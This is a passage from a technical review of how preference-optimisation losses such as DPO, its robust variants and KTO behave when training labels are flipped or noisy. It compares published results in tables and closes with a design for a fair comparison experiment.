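Both corrections used the true flip rate, yet they made almost no difference after one epoch. This is because, when u is near zero, rDPO multiplies the DPO weight by 1/(1 − 2ε) and cDPO multiplies it by 1 − 2ε, and the optimiser removes most of the effect of such constant factors. With β at 0.01, u reaches 1 only when the gap between the two implied rewards reaches 100 nats, so the margins were probably small for much of the first epoch. The three losses diverge only as the margins grow, and then they rank in the order their optimal margins would suggest, with rDPO first and cDPO last.

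Small margins may also explain how flips affected DPO in this experiment. As long as every pair has about the same weight, each flipped pair cancels a correct one, so a flip rate of ε leaves 1 − 2ε of the training signal. A flip rate of 25% should then harm results as much as halving the length of training. We can check this by sorting Luo and colleagues' eight DPO results by the number of epochs multiplied by 1 − 2ε.

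| Epochs | Flipped pairs | Epochs × (1 − 2ε) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.4 | 26.4 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.6 | 30.1 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.8 | 33.6 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.8 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0% | 1.0 | 37.8 |
| 2 | 20% | 1.2 | 41.7 |
| 2 | 10% | 1.6 | 45.9 |
| 2 | 0% | 2.0 | 50.0 |

The win rates rise smoothly, and the two settings with the same product differ by less than a point. Two epochs with a fifth of the labels reversed produced a better model than one epoch on the original labels. The close fit suggests that the flips mainly slowed DPO down, though it may be partly luck, since the learning rate followed a different schedule in the shorter runs and all eight results come from one small model.

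The models' accuracy at ranking held-out pairs supports this. After two epochs, DPO ranked 66.7% of unflipped test pairs correctly when trained on the original labels and 65.3% when trained with 30% of them flipped. The same change lowered its win rate by 15.5 points. With the flips, DPO learned nearly the same order of answers but didn't move as far towards the better ones, as the theory of random flips predicts.

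The slowdown can't fully explain the damage in longer training. In Nishimori and colleagues' test with handwritten digits, the logistic loss's accuracy fell sharply over 100 epochs, probably because of memorisation. On film reviews, Fujisawa and colleagues found that the other losses stopped improving early while Hölder-DPO kept improving. The damage therefore depends on the stage of training as well as on the flip rate and the data, the two factors Im and Li's theory covers.

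The scores of PLC-DPO and RW-DPO changed even more with training length. After one epoch on the original labels, they scored 48.5 and 48.8, about 11 points above DPO and almost the same as DPO after two epochs. With 30% of the labels flipped, their one-epoch scores fell to 32.6 and 31.6, a larger drop in points than DPO's. Their scores stopped depending on the flip rate only after two epochs.

Luo and colleagues explain that these methods need a policy that has already learned something, because they compute their corrections from its margins. Liu and colleagues report the same limitation. Without its warm-up period, CompassDPO could do worse than ordinary DPO.

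Epochs are a poor unit for comparing these studies because they differ in length. Luo and colleagues trained for two epochs, which came to 621 updates of 64 pairs each. Cho and colleagues trained for one epoch of roughly 64,000 pairs, or about 1,000 updates, which may be why PLC-DPO already resisted flipped pairs within one epoch.

The effect of training length also weakens one of Luo and colleagues' main claims, that RW-DPO trained on flipped labels beats DPO trained on clean ones. The clean-label DPO model improved greatly between its first and second epochs and may not have finished learning. A third epoch could have closed the gap of 3 to 5 points.

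### Do the corrections find the flipped pairs?

When labels are flipped at random, the methods that judge each pair separately have usually beaten cDPO and rDPO. The evidence is mixed on whether they do better because they identify the wrong labels.

Luo and colleagues measured how much of each method's correction fell on the pairs they had flipped. PLC-DPO's correction placed about 11% of its total weight on reversed labels. At flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, the flipped pairs received 10%, 20% and 30% of that correction, exactly what random choice would give. RW-DPO's correction was smaller, at 3 to 5%, but 26 to 51% of it fell on flipped pairs. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11 to 13% of the others.

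Yet the two methods had almost identical win rates. If PLC-DPO chose which pairs to correct no better than chance, finding the flipped pairs can't explain its steady score.

Cho and colleagues report a clearer separation between flipped and unflipped pairs than Luo and colleagues do. With 20% random flips, PLC-DPO gave flipped pairs an average flipped share of 0.47, compared with 0.20 for the rest. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher share than a randomly chosen unflipped one 73% of the time. Cho and colleagues accumulated estimates during training, while Luo and colleagues recomputed them with the final model. By then the policy may have partly learned the wrong labels, which would make flipped pairs look correct.

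After one epoch on the original labels, both methods ranked about 62% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 64.7% for DPO, although judges preferred their answers to DPO's. A plausible reason is that correcting pairs the policy contradicts reinforces whatever the policy has already learned, because those pairs no longer counteract it. This would help when what the policy learned early is mostly right, even if the contradicted labels are correct, and would explain why these methods also beat DPO without added flips. No one has tested this directly, for example by giving DPO a higher learning rate or more epochs until its margins match theirs.

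It is also unclear whether reversing suspicious labels works better than discounting them. When Cho and colleagues removed the option of reversing a label, PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO fell from 59.0% to 51.6%. A version that only reduced the weight of uncertain pairs reached 53.4%. In Liu and colleagues' tests of CompassDPO, by contrast, capping large losses helped more than mixing in reversed ones. RW-DPO never reversed a label in Luo and colleagues' language-model tests, because its settings kept every reliability above one half.

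Dropping the pairs entirely may discard useful data. Liu and colleagues compared their partial cap with a version that removed the worst-fitting pairs from each batch. Removal made the model slightly safer, but it lowered scores on general knowledge and conversation and made the model refuse more harmless requests. Some of the removed pairs were evidently difficult rather than wrong.

Hölder-DPO can look for wrong labels after training. It estimates the share of labels that are wrong and flags that share of the pairs, starting with those whose labels are least likely under the model. With 40% of the film-review pairs flipped and γ set to 2, it estimated that 24% were wrong. Of the pairs it flagged, 93% were truly flipped, so it found a little over half of all the flipped pairs. Raising γ to 6 gave a more accurate estimate of 41%, but the share of flagged pairs that were truly flipped fell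 to 83%.

The method estimated that about 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF were wrong, with no flips added. When Fujisawa and colleagues deleted the flagged pairs, DPO trained on the rest outperformed Hölder-DPO trained on the full dataset. This suggests a robust loss may be more useful for cleaning the data than for training the final model, although only their group has tested this.

### Flips that follow a pattern

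Nearly all of these results concern random flips, but real annotators probably make more mistakes on some kinds of pairs than on others. Luo and colleagues compared three patterns of mistakes in a simulation where they knew the true preferences. The model was linear, so its preferences could be represented as a direction in feature space. The table gives the average angle between the learned and true directions, in radians, so lower is better.

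| Loss | Random flips | Flips tied to an irrelevant feature | Flips on clear-cut pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.383 | 0.591 | 0.150 |
| rDPO | 0.383 | 0.592 | 0.147 |
| PLC-DPO | 0.377 | 0.577 | 0.111 |
| Exact noisy likelihood | 0.374 | 0.571 | 0.093 |
| RW-DPO | 0.378 | 0.566 | 0.092 |
| DPO on corrected labels | 0.150 | 0.153 | 0.078 |

The flip rates ranged from 10 to 40% in the first two columns and were 5 or 10% in the third. Under random flips, no method gave a noticeably better direction than DPO. The corrections did improve DPO's estimate of preference strength, which is what random flips distort on average.

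In the second column, annotators were more likely to err when an irrelevant feature was high, as might happen with answers full of technical terms. These flips pulled DPO towards the wrong direction, and rDPO did not correct this. The best methods helped a little at low flip rates. At a 40% flip rate, every method was off by about 58 degrees.

Discounting helped most when annotators made careless mistakes on easy pairs. RW-DPO removed most of the extra error that those flips caused, and the exact noisy likelihood did just as well. Like rDPO, the exact noisy likelihood assumes one flip rate for the whole dataset, but its curve discounts contradicted pairs. So the shape of the curve mattered more than estimating a separate reliability for each pair. KTO's curve has a similar shape and might bring a similar benefit, but the simulation didn't include KTO.

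Mistakes on difficult pairs are a harder problem. In a separate test, Cho and colleagues flipped hard pairs and checked how well PLC-DPO's estimates separated them from unflipped ones. Perfect separation would score 1 and guessing would score 0.5.

| Hard pairs flipped | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation score | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

With 20% of pairs flipped at random, the score was 0.73. At the two lowest rates in the table, the flipped pairs looked more trustworthy than the untouched ones. This makes sense if the policy tends to contradict the original labels of hard pairs, because flipping those labels makes them agree with the policy. Cho and colleagues caution that some of the untouched pairs have natural errors, which would lower the score.

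They also replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose answers had equal scores, so that neither order was correct. PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% to 68.5%. RE-PO, which has no category for ties, reached only 51.6%.

No loss can find every wrong label. Luo and colleagues prove that even a method that knows the true rewards exactly will sometimes misjudge whether a label was flipped, if it has one label per pair and considers a flip as likely as a correct record. For a reward gap of d, the probability of this error is 1/(1 + e^d), which is 27% for a gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3. Identifying all the flips among 20,000 pairs would require gaps of about 10, at which an annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model would almost never choose the worse answer. For closer pairs, only more judgements of the same two answers can show which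 label is wrong.

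## Whether KTO has been shown to beat DPO on noisy data

The studies of flipped pairs compare DPO only with other pairwise losses, not with KTO. The claim that KTO copes better with noisy data is therefore based on theory and on the benchmark results of Ethayarajh and colleagues. For their main comparison, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback for one epoch with each loss. All scores in the table are percentages, and TyDi QA tests question answering in several languages.

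| Benchmark | Before training | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| HumanEval | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 |
| MMLU | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 |
| TyDi QA | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 |

KTO's largest lead over DPO was 13.5 points, on GSM8K. The two methods scored within a point of each other on HumanEval and MMLU. On TyDi QA, KTO scored 5.3 points below DPO and also did worse than the model it started from.

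A second comparison used a Mistral model and the OpenAssistant conversations. GPT-4 preferred the KTO model's answers to those in the dataset 65.2% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the DPO model. This difference was not statistically significant. Human judges, over 214 comparisons for each model, preferred the KTO model's answers 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1%, a difference that was significant at the 5% level. The human judges and GPT-4 agreed on only about two thirds of individual verdicts.

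Ethayarajh and colleagues say that noisy, contradictory feedback in public datasets explains why KTO matched or beat DPO, and that noise in synthetic feedback helps explain the UltraFeedback results. But they didn't flip any labels or compare cleaner data with noisier data. They infer the role of noise from KTO's results, which could have other causes.

They also offer two explanations that don't involve wrong labels. One is that KTO uses data more efficiently, but this can't be the full explanation, because KTO still beat DPO when it saw only one answer per prompt. The other comes from their Theorem 4.2, which shows that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the preferences between those answers, but does change the value KTO assigns to each one if the reference point stays fixed. Fitting preferences therefore doesn't determine how good people find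 each answer, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may be why KTO's lead was larger with human judges than with GPT-4.

### Other explanations for KTO's lead

The learning rate is one possible cause. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that it affects results more than any other setting. KTO works best at a higher rate than DPO, but their experiments use DPO's default rate for both unless they state otherwise. This probably held KTO back, so it's hard to argue that they set up the comparison to favour it. But they don't report tuning DPO for UltraFeedback either, and its default settings may have suited this dataset badly, since DPO gained only 1 point on GSM8K and lost 2.2 on BIG-Bench Hard.

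Answer length and supervised fine-tuning mattered in another set of experiments, which used Pythia and Llama models and a mixture of HH-RLHF, SHP and OpenAssistant data. Without supervised fine-tuning, KTO was significantly better than DPO on the Llama models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. With it, the two methods performed about equally well. The preference labels were equally noisy either way, so noise alone can't explain why the gap depended on fine-tuning.

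Answer length probably explains part of KTO's advantage. Without supervised fine-tuning first, DPO models wrote much longer answers and sometimes invented whole conversations, while KTO models' answers stayed roughly the same length. The GPT-4 judge was instructed to consider conciseness as well as helpfulness and harmlessness, so rambling would have lowered DPO's win rate. This doesn't explain the UltraFeedback results, because that model had already had supervised fine-tuning on a similar dataset.

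KTO may also have gained from imitating good answers. It directly raises the probability of a desirable answer, whereas DPO only has to widen the gap between two answers. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained KTO on desirable answers alone with a small β, the results resembled supervised fine-tuning. The UltraFeedback model had not seen that dataset's preferred answers, so it could still learn from them.

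Another baseline in the KTO paper shows that a loss can match DPO on noisy human data without treating contradicted labels as KTO does. This baseline, a simplified PPO trained on existing answers with a reward of +1 for the better answer and −1 for the worse, did as well as DPO on every model except the largest Llama. Like KTO, it gives less weight to a contradicted "desirable" label, but it gives more weight to a contradicted "undesirable" one.

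None of this rules out noise as a cause. KTO's value-function ablation suggests that the shape of the loss matters, and a loss that gives less weight to contradicted labels should help if some of those labels are wrong. Measuring how much it helps requires an experiment that varies the amount of noise and holds everything else fixed.

### The missing comparison

A search of research papers on text, code, images and speech found no experiment that trained both KTO and DPO on deliberately corrupted labels. The search may have missed one, but the main studies of flipped pairs don't include such an experiment. Im and Li analyse DPO, IPO and SLiC. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), which trains reward models that check each other's data, flips 20% and 40% of pairs and compares its method with DPO, cDPO, rDPO and ROPO. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025), which studies noise that depends on the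 content of the answers, uses DPO, IPO, rDPO and cDPO as baselines. These studies may leave out losses for single answers, such as KTO, because they propose or analyse methods for pairs.

The closest thing to a test is a code-generation study with unreliable labels. In *DSTC*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had the 15-billion-parameter StarCoder2 model write both programs and tests for them. Many of the tests were wrong, so passing one was weak evidence that a program worked. The team trained the model with DPO and with KTO, once on preference data from a baseline selection method and once on data from their own method, DSTC. DSTC labels programs that pass many tests as preferred and those that pass few as rejected, and it attaches a test to each program in the training data.

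The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved on the first attempt. The last column, calculated for this report, is the unweighted average of all eight scores that the study reports.

| Training | HumanEval | HumanEval Plus | MBPP | BigCodeBench Instruct, hard | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0 | 62.2 | 75.2 | 12.2 | 47.5 |
| DPO, baseline data | 70.1 | 62.2 | 76.9 | 12.2 | 47.8 |
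| KTO, baseline data | 62.8 | 54.3 | 74.9 | 8.1 | 45.2 |
| DPO, DSTC data | 74.4 | 66.5 | 76.4 | 12.8 | 49.2 |
| KTO, DSTC data | 73.8 | 66.5 | 75.9 | 14.2 | 49.3 |

The two losses did equally well on the more reliable data. On the less reliable data, KTO scored 9.2 points lower on HumanEval than the untrained model, while DPO scored 1.9 points lower. If KTO were generally more robust, we would expect it to have dropped less than DPO.

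The result is still weak evidence against KTO. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gap between the two losses is 12 problems, and HumanEval Plus reuses the same problems with stricter tests. The two losses tied on BigCodeBench's full sets. Both runs used a learning rate of 0.0000005, a tenth of what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO, and β was 0.3 for KTO but 0.2 for DPO. DSTC changes the format of the training data as well as its accuracy, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to better labels.

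In *SeaPO*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) studied pairs in which the rejected answer may be nearly as good as the chosen one. They started from UltraFeedback, which has four answers per prompt, and used one as the good example and a random one of the other three as the bad example. Their method replaces the bad example with a copy of the good one into which the model has inserted a factual error, a flaw in logic or an invented detail. They then trained with KTO on each version of the data.

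| Model | Before training | KTO, original bad examples | KTO, spoiled copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 49.1 | 48.1 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 64.3 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 71.3 | 71.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 57.3 | 58.4 | 60.9 |

These scores are averages over tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding, knowledge and truthfulness. KTO gained little from the original examples and more from the spoiled copies, which suggests that it doesn't simply ignore "undesirable" labels on decent answers. However, the models also learned about specific kinds of error from the spoiled copies. Much of the improvement was on the truthfulness test, and the Llama model became worse at mathematics and reasoning.

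Rao and colleagues used KTO in all of these runs, so the results can't show whether DPO would have performed better or worse on the original pairs.

Some researchers nevertheless treat KTO's robustness as established. *Direct Image-to-Modern Vietnamese Translation of Han-Nom Manuscripts via Multimodal RLHF Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies both losses to translating historical documents, states that KTO suits undesirable responses that are "noisy, sparse, or incompletely paired". KTO's data format does make it suitable for unpaired responses, but its suitability for noisy ones still needs evidence.

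Other sources are more cautious about KTO on noisy data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), a practical handbook, recommends robust DPO, IPO or TR-DPO (a variant that updates the reference policy during training), but not KTO, for data with 15% label noise. Cho and colleagues list KTO among methods that change the form of supervision and discuss methods for noisy labels separately.

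### Why equal flip rates aren't equal noise

Researchers comparing the two losses on noisy data must choose whether to flip pairs or single labels. If they flip 20% of the pairs and then split every pair into single answers for KTO, each flipped pair produces two wrong labels. Both losses then train on data with a 20% error rate, but KTO's errors are paired, because both answers from a flipped pair are mislabeled.

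Suppose the researcher starts with one correct and one incorrect answer to each prompt and flips each answer's label independently with probability 0.2. Both labels stay correct with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and both are flipped with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. In the remaining 32% of cases, the two answers have the same label, which is desirable half of the time and undesirable the other half.

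DPO can't use a pair whose answers have the same label. If the researcher drops those pairs, 68% of the original pairs remain, and DPO trains on data in which 5.9% of pairs (4 in 68) are reversed. KTO trains on data in which 20% of labels are flipped.

| What the researcher flips | Pairs left for DPO | Share of those reversed | Wrong single labels for KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of pairs | 100% | 20% | 20% |
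| 20% of single answers | 68% | 5.9% | 20% |
| 33.3% of single answers | 56% | 20% | 33.3% |

Flipping 20% of the labels on single answers is therefore much milder for DPO than flipping 20% of the pairs. A researcher would have to flip a third of the single-answer labels to give DPO a 20% flip rate.

The average training signal is less affected than these figures suggest. With 20% of pairs flipped, the net signal is 60% of the original. With 20% of single answers flipped, 64 of every 100 original pairs remain in the correct order and 4 are reversed, so the net signal is again 60%. The second dataset has fewer conflicting examples, so DPO would need less extra data. At the start of training, when all pairs have nearly the same weight, it would need about 1.9 times as much data as with clean labels, compared with 2.8 times when pairs are flipped.

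Independent flips can also give both answers to a prompt the same label. KTO then raises the probability of both if they are labelled "desirable" and lowers it if they are labelled "undesirable". Two answers to one prompt usually share much of their wording and content, so each such case pushes the policy towards or away from what they have in common. These pushes cancel on average if the two cases are equally frequent, but they still make KTO's updates vary more. DPO largely avoids this variation because its update depends on the difference between the two answers.

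### Correct comparisons that become wrong labels

Splitting a pair can create an error even if the annotator made none. In the egg example, "About ten minutes" is a good answer, and so is a longer one that also explains how to tell when the yolk is firm. An annotator can legitimately prefer the short one, but after the split the longer one is labeled "undesirable", which is wrong if the label is supposed to mean that the answer is bad.

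A simple case shows how common such errors could be. Suppose half of all answers are acceptable, the two answers in a pair are independent, and annotators always prefer an acceptable answer to an unacceptable one. A quarter of the pairs then contain two acceptable answers and another quarter two unacceptable ones. Each of these pairs produces one wrong label when split, so 25% of the single labels are wrong even though every comparison is right. If annotators also reverse 20% of the pairs, the share rises to 35%. The increase is 10 points because reversing a pair adds wrong labels only when one answer is acceptable and the other isn't.

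The DSTC study provides real data for measuring this. Liu and colleagues checked the programs with tests written by a much larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2. In the baseline data, 45.1% of the chosen programs and 23.1% of the rejected ones were correct. In 26.2% of pairs, the chosen program was correct and the rejected one was not. (One sentence in the paper describes this last figure as the share of ties, but the baseline figures don't fit that reading.) The shares of the other combinations can be calculated by subtraction.

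| Chosen program | Rejected program | Baseline data | DSTC data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | 26.2% | 36.9% |
| Wrong | Correct | 4.2% | 1.7% |
| Correct | Correct | 18.9% | 15.0% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50.7% | 46.4% |

Few of the baseline pairs are reversed. About 70% are ties, which give DPO no information about correctness but don't systematically favour wrong programs. When the same data are used as single labels, though, 39% of the labels are errors, because more than half of the "desirable" programs are wrong and nearly a quarter of the "undesirable" ones are right. Ties account for almost 90% of those errors. In the DSTC data, 32% of the labels are errors.

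This may help explain why KTO did badly on the baseline data, but it's not a complete explanation. Correct programs are labelled "desirable" 66% of the time and wrong ones 42% of the time, so with equal weights KTO should still, on average, make correct programs more likely and wrong ones less likely, though only weakly. The calculation also assumes that KTO trains on the same pairs, but Liu and colleagues' procedure for DSTC lets KTO keep some chosen programs that have no rejected partner.

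Whether a splitting error counts as noise depends on the aim. Marking the slower of two good programs "undesirable" is useful if the developer wants the better one, but it's a mistake if the label is meant to record whether the program works. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect that a less naive way of converting pairs would improve KTO. For data with scores, they suggest calling an answer desirable only when its score is above a threshold, which allows both answers to a prompt to have the same label. They also suggest giving more weight to extreme scores.

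### Strict and lenient raters

Labels people give directly to single answers don't have splitting errors, but they depend on how strict each rater is. Suppose a rater with leniency b approves of an answer of quality q with probability σ(q + b). A lenient rater with b = 1 approves of an answer of quality 0 about 73% of the time. A strict rater with b = −1 approves of a better answer, with quality 1, only 50% of the time. If the lenient rater sees the worse answer and the strict rater sees the better one, the worse answer is more likely to be labeled "desirable".

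When the same rater compares both answers, leniency cancels out because it adds b to both qualities and the Bradley-Terry model uses only their difference. Each rater would prefer the better answer 73% of the time.

Assigning answers to raters at random removes the bias, but differences in strictness still weaken the signal. If half the raters are lenient and half are strict, they approve the worse answer 50% of the time and the better one 69% of the time. If all raters had average strictness, the rates would be 50% and 73%. The mix of raters shrinks the gap by almost a fifth, and would shrink it further if the raters differed more.

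The bias returns if strict raters tend to see certain prompts. For example, professional programmers may rate the coding answers and be harder to please than the people who rate recipes. KTO then gets mostly "undesirable" labels on coding prompts and lowers the probability of good answers. Its reference point can't correct for this, because all the examples in a microbatch share it. DPO isn't affected as long as the same person judges both answers. Theorem 4.2 describes the same difference between the methods, since a change that affects every answer to a prompt equally has no effect on preferences but does affect KTO's values. Such a change gives KTO information that comparisons lack if it reflects how good the answers are, but it's noise if it only reflects who rated them.

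The men in Ali and colleagues' study found answers less toxic than the women did, so a fixed threshold would have given the two groups different shares of "desirable" labels. There are no direct measurements of this effect on KTO, and the nearest controlled experiment concerns reward models. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2, using graded labels instead of a simple choice. One condition shifted the labels systematically to imitate badly calibrated annotators, and another replaced some of the labels with random ones.

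The original reward model scored 84.3% on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model ranks two answers correctly. With shifted labels, the score stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% at every noise level. With random labels, it fell to 80.4% when a quarter of the data were affected and to 75.7% when half were. A reward model trained on graded labels can therefore tolerate a consistent bias much better than random errors. The experiment can't show how the same bias would affect KTO, whose binary labels discard the grades.

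### What a fair test would look like

A fair test needs data in which both the pairs and the single labels are correct before anyone adds noise. Mathematics problems with known answers would work, because a researcher could generate several solutions to each problem and keep one that reaches the right answer and one that doesn't. Splitting such a pair into single labels creates no errors. A second dataset should cover matters of taste. It could use the MultiPref pairs on which all annotators agreed, with separate ratings of whether each answer is acceptable.

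The researcher should then add noise in two ways. In one set of runs, the researcher flips the labels on some pairs, then splits all the pairs into single answers for KTO, so that both losses train on the same information. In the other set, the researcher flips the labels on some single answers, then rebuilds the pairs for DPO. DPO can't use a pair whose two answers have the same label, so a further KTO run should use only the answers that DPO can use. Otherwise KTO might do better only because it has more data. The flip rates should range from zero to about 40%, and the researcher should report the error rate for both pairs and single answers.

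Comparing DPO, the sigmoid version of SymPO, BCO and KTO would separate the effect of unpaired data from the effect of the loss's shape, because these four losses cover every combination of data format and loss shape. KTO's two weights should be equal to keep its loss symmetric. The experiment should measure how each loss's lead over DPO changes as the share of flipped labels rises.

| Losses whose lead over DPO grows with the flip rate | Likely explanation |
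|---|---|
| KTO and SymPO, but not BCO | The shape of the loss |
| KTO and BCO, but not SymPO | The absence of pairs |
| KTO only | The combination, or KTO's reference point |
| None | KTO's advantage, if any, has little to do with noise |

BCO isn't a perfect control, since it also has its own baseline. A version of KTO with a logistic loss and the original reference point would show whether the baseline matters. The test could also check Ethayarajh and colleagues' own prediction that DPO does better when the data contain little enough noise. If they are right, DPO should lead at a flip rate of zero and KTO should overtake it at some higher rate.

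The researcher should tune the learning rate, β and number of epochs separately for each loss, using the same number of trials for each. The learning rates tried should span at least 0.0000005 to 0.000005, the defaults that Ethayarajh and colleagues give for DPO and KTO respectively at 8 billion parameters. Flipped labels slow learning, so the best settings for clean labels may train the model too little on noisy ones, and the researcher should repeat the search at each flip rate. A good first test would follow the simulation by Luo and colleagues, who tuned every method on clean validation data and compared the methods on the same simulated datasets. A second search using noisy validation data would be closer to what developers can do in practice.

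A batch of 256 pairs contains as many answers as a batch of 512 single examples, and Liu and colleagues matched the two losses this way in the DSTC study. The two halves of a split pair should not be adjacent in a KTO microbatch, because KTO estimates its reference point by joining each prompt to the next example's answer. That answer is supposed to be mismatched, but it isn't if both examples have the same prompt.

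All the models should start from the same supervised fine-tuned model, and the researcher should record their answer lengths. For mathematics, the main score can be the share of problems solved. For open-ended prompts, it can be the win rate against one fixed model trained on clean labels, together with accuracy on unflipped pairs.

The probabilities that DPO assigns to preferences would be a poor main score for comparing it with KTO, because KTO doesn't estimate them. Liang and colleagues also conclude that DPO is not noise-tolerant because flipped labels pull these probabilities towards 50%, but the order of the answers stays the same.

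With more training runs, the test can detect smaller effects. In Luo and colleagues' experiments with 2,000 prompts, DPO's win rate varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 1.8 points. If the standard deviation is 1 point and each setting has three runs, the change in one loss's lead over the other from one flip rate to another has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Such a test could detect a change of 3 points but would probably miss a change of 1 point.

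The researcher should also record how much of the total gradient weight falls on flipped examples. At a flip rate of 20%, their share starts at 20% for every loss. Under DPO it should rise as the policy learns the correct pattern and contradicts the flipped labels more strongly. Under KTO it should stay close to 20% until the policy starts to memorise individual labels, because an answer has the same weight whichever label it has. If the share rises under DPO as expected but DPO's results fall no faster than KTO's, the difference between the two weight curves matters less in practice than in theory.
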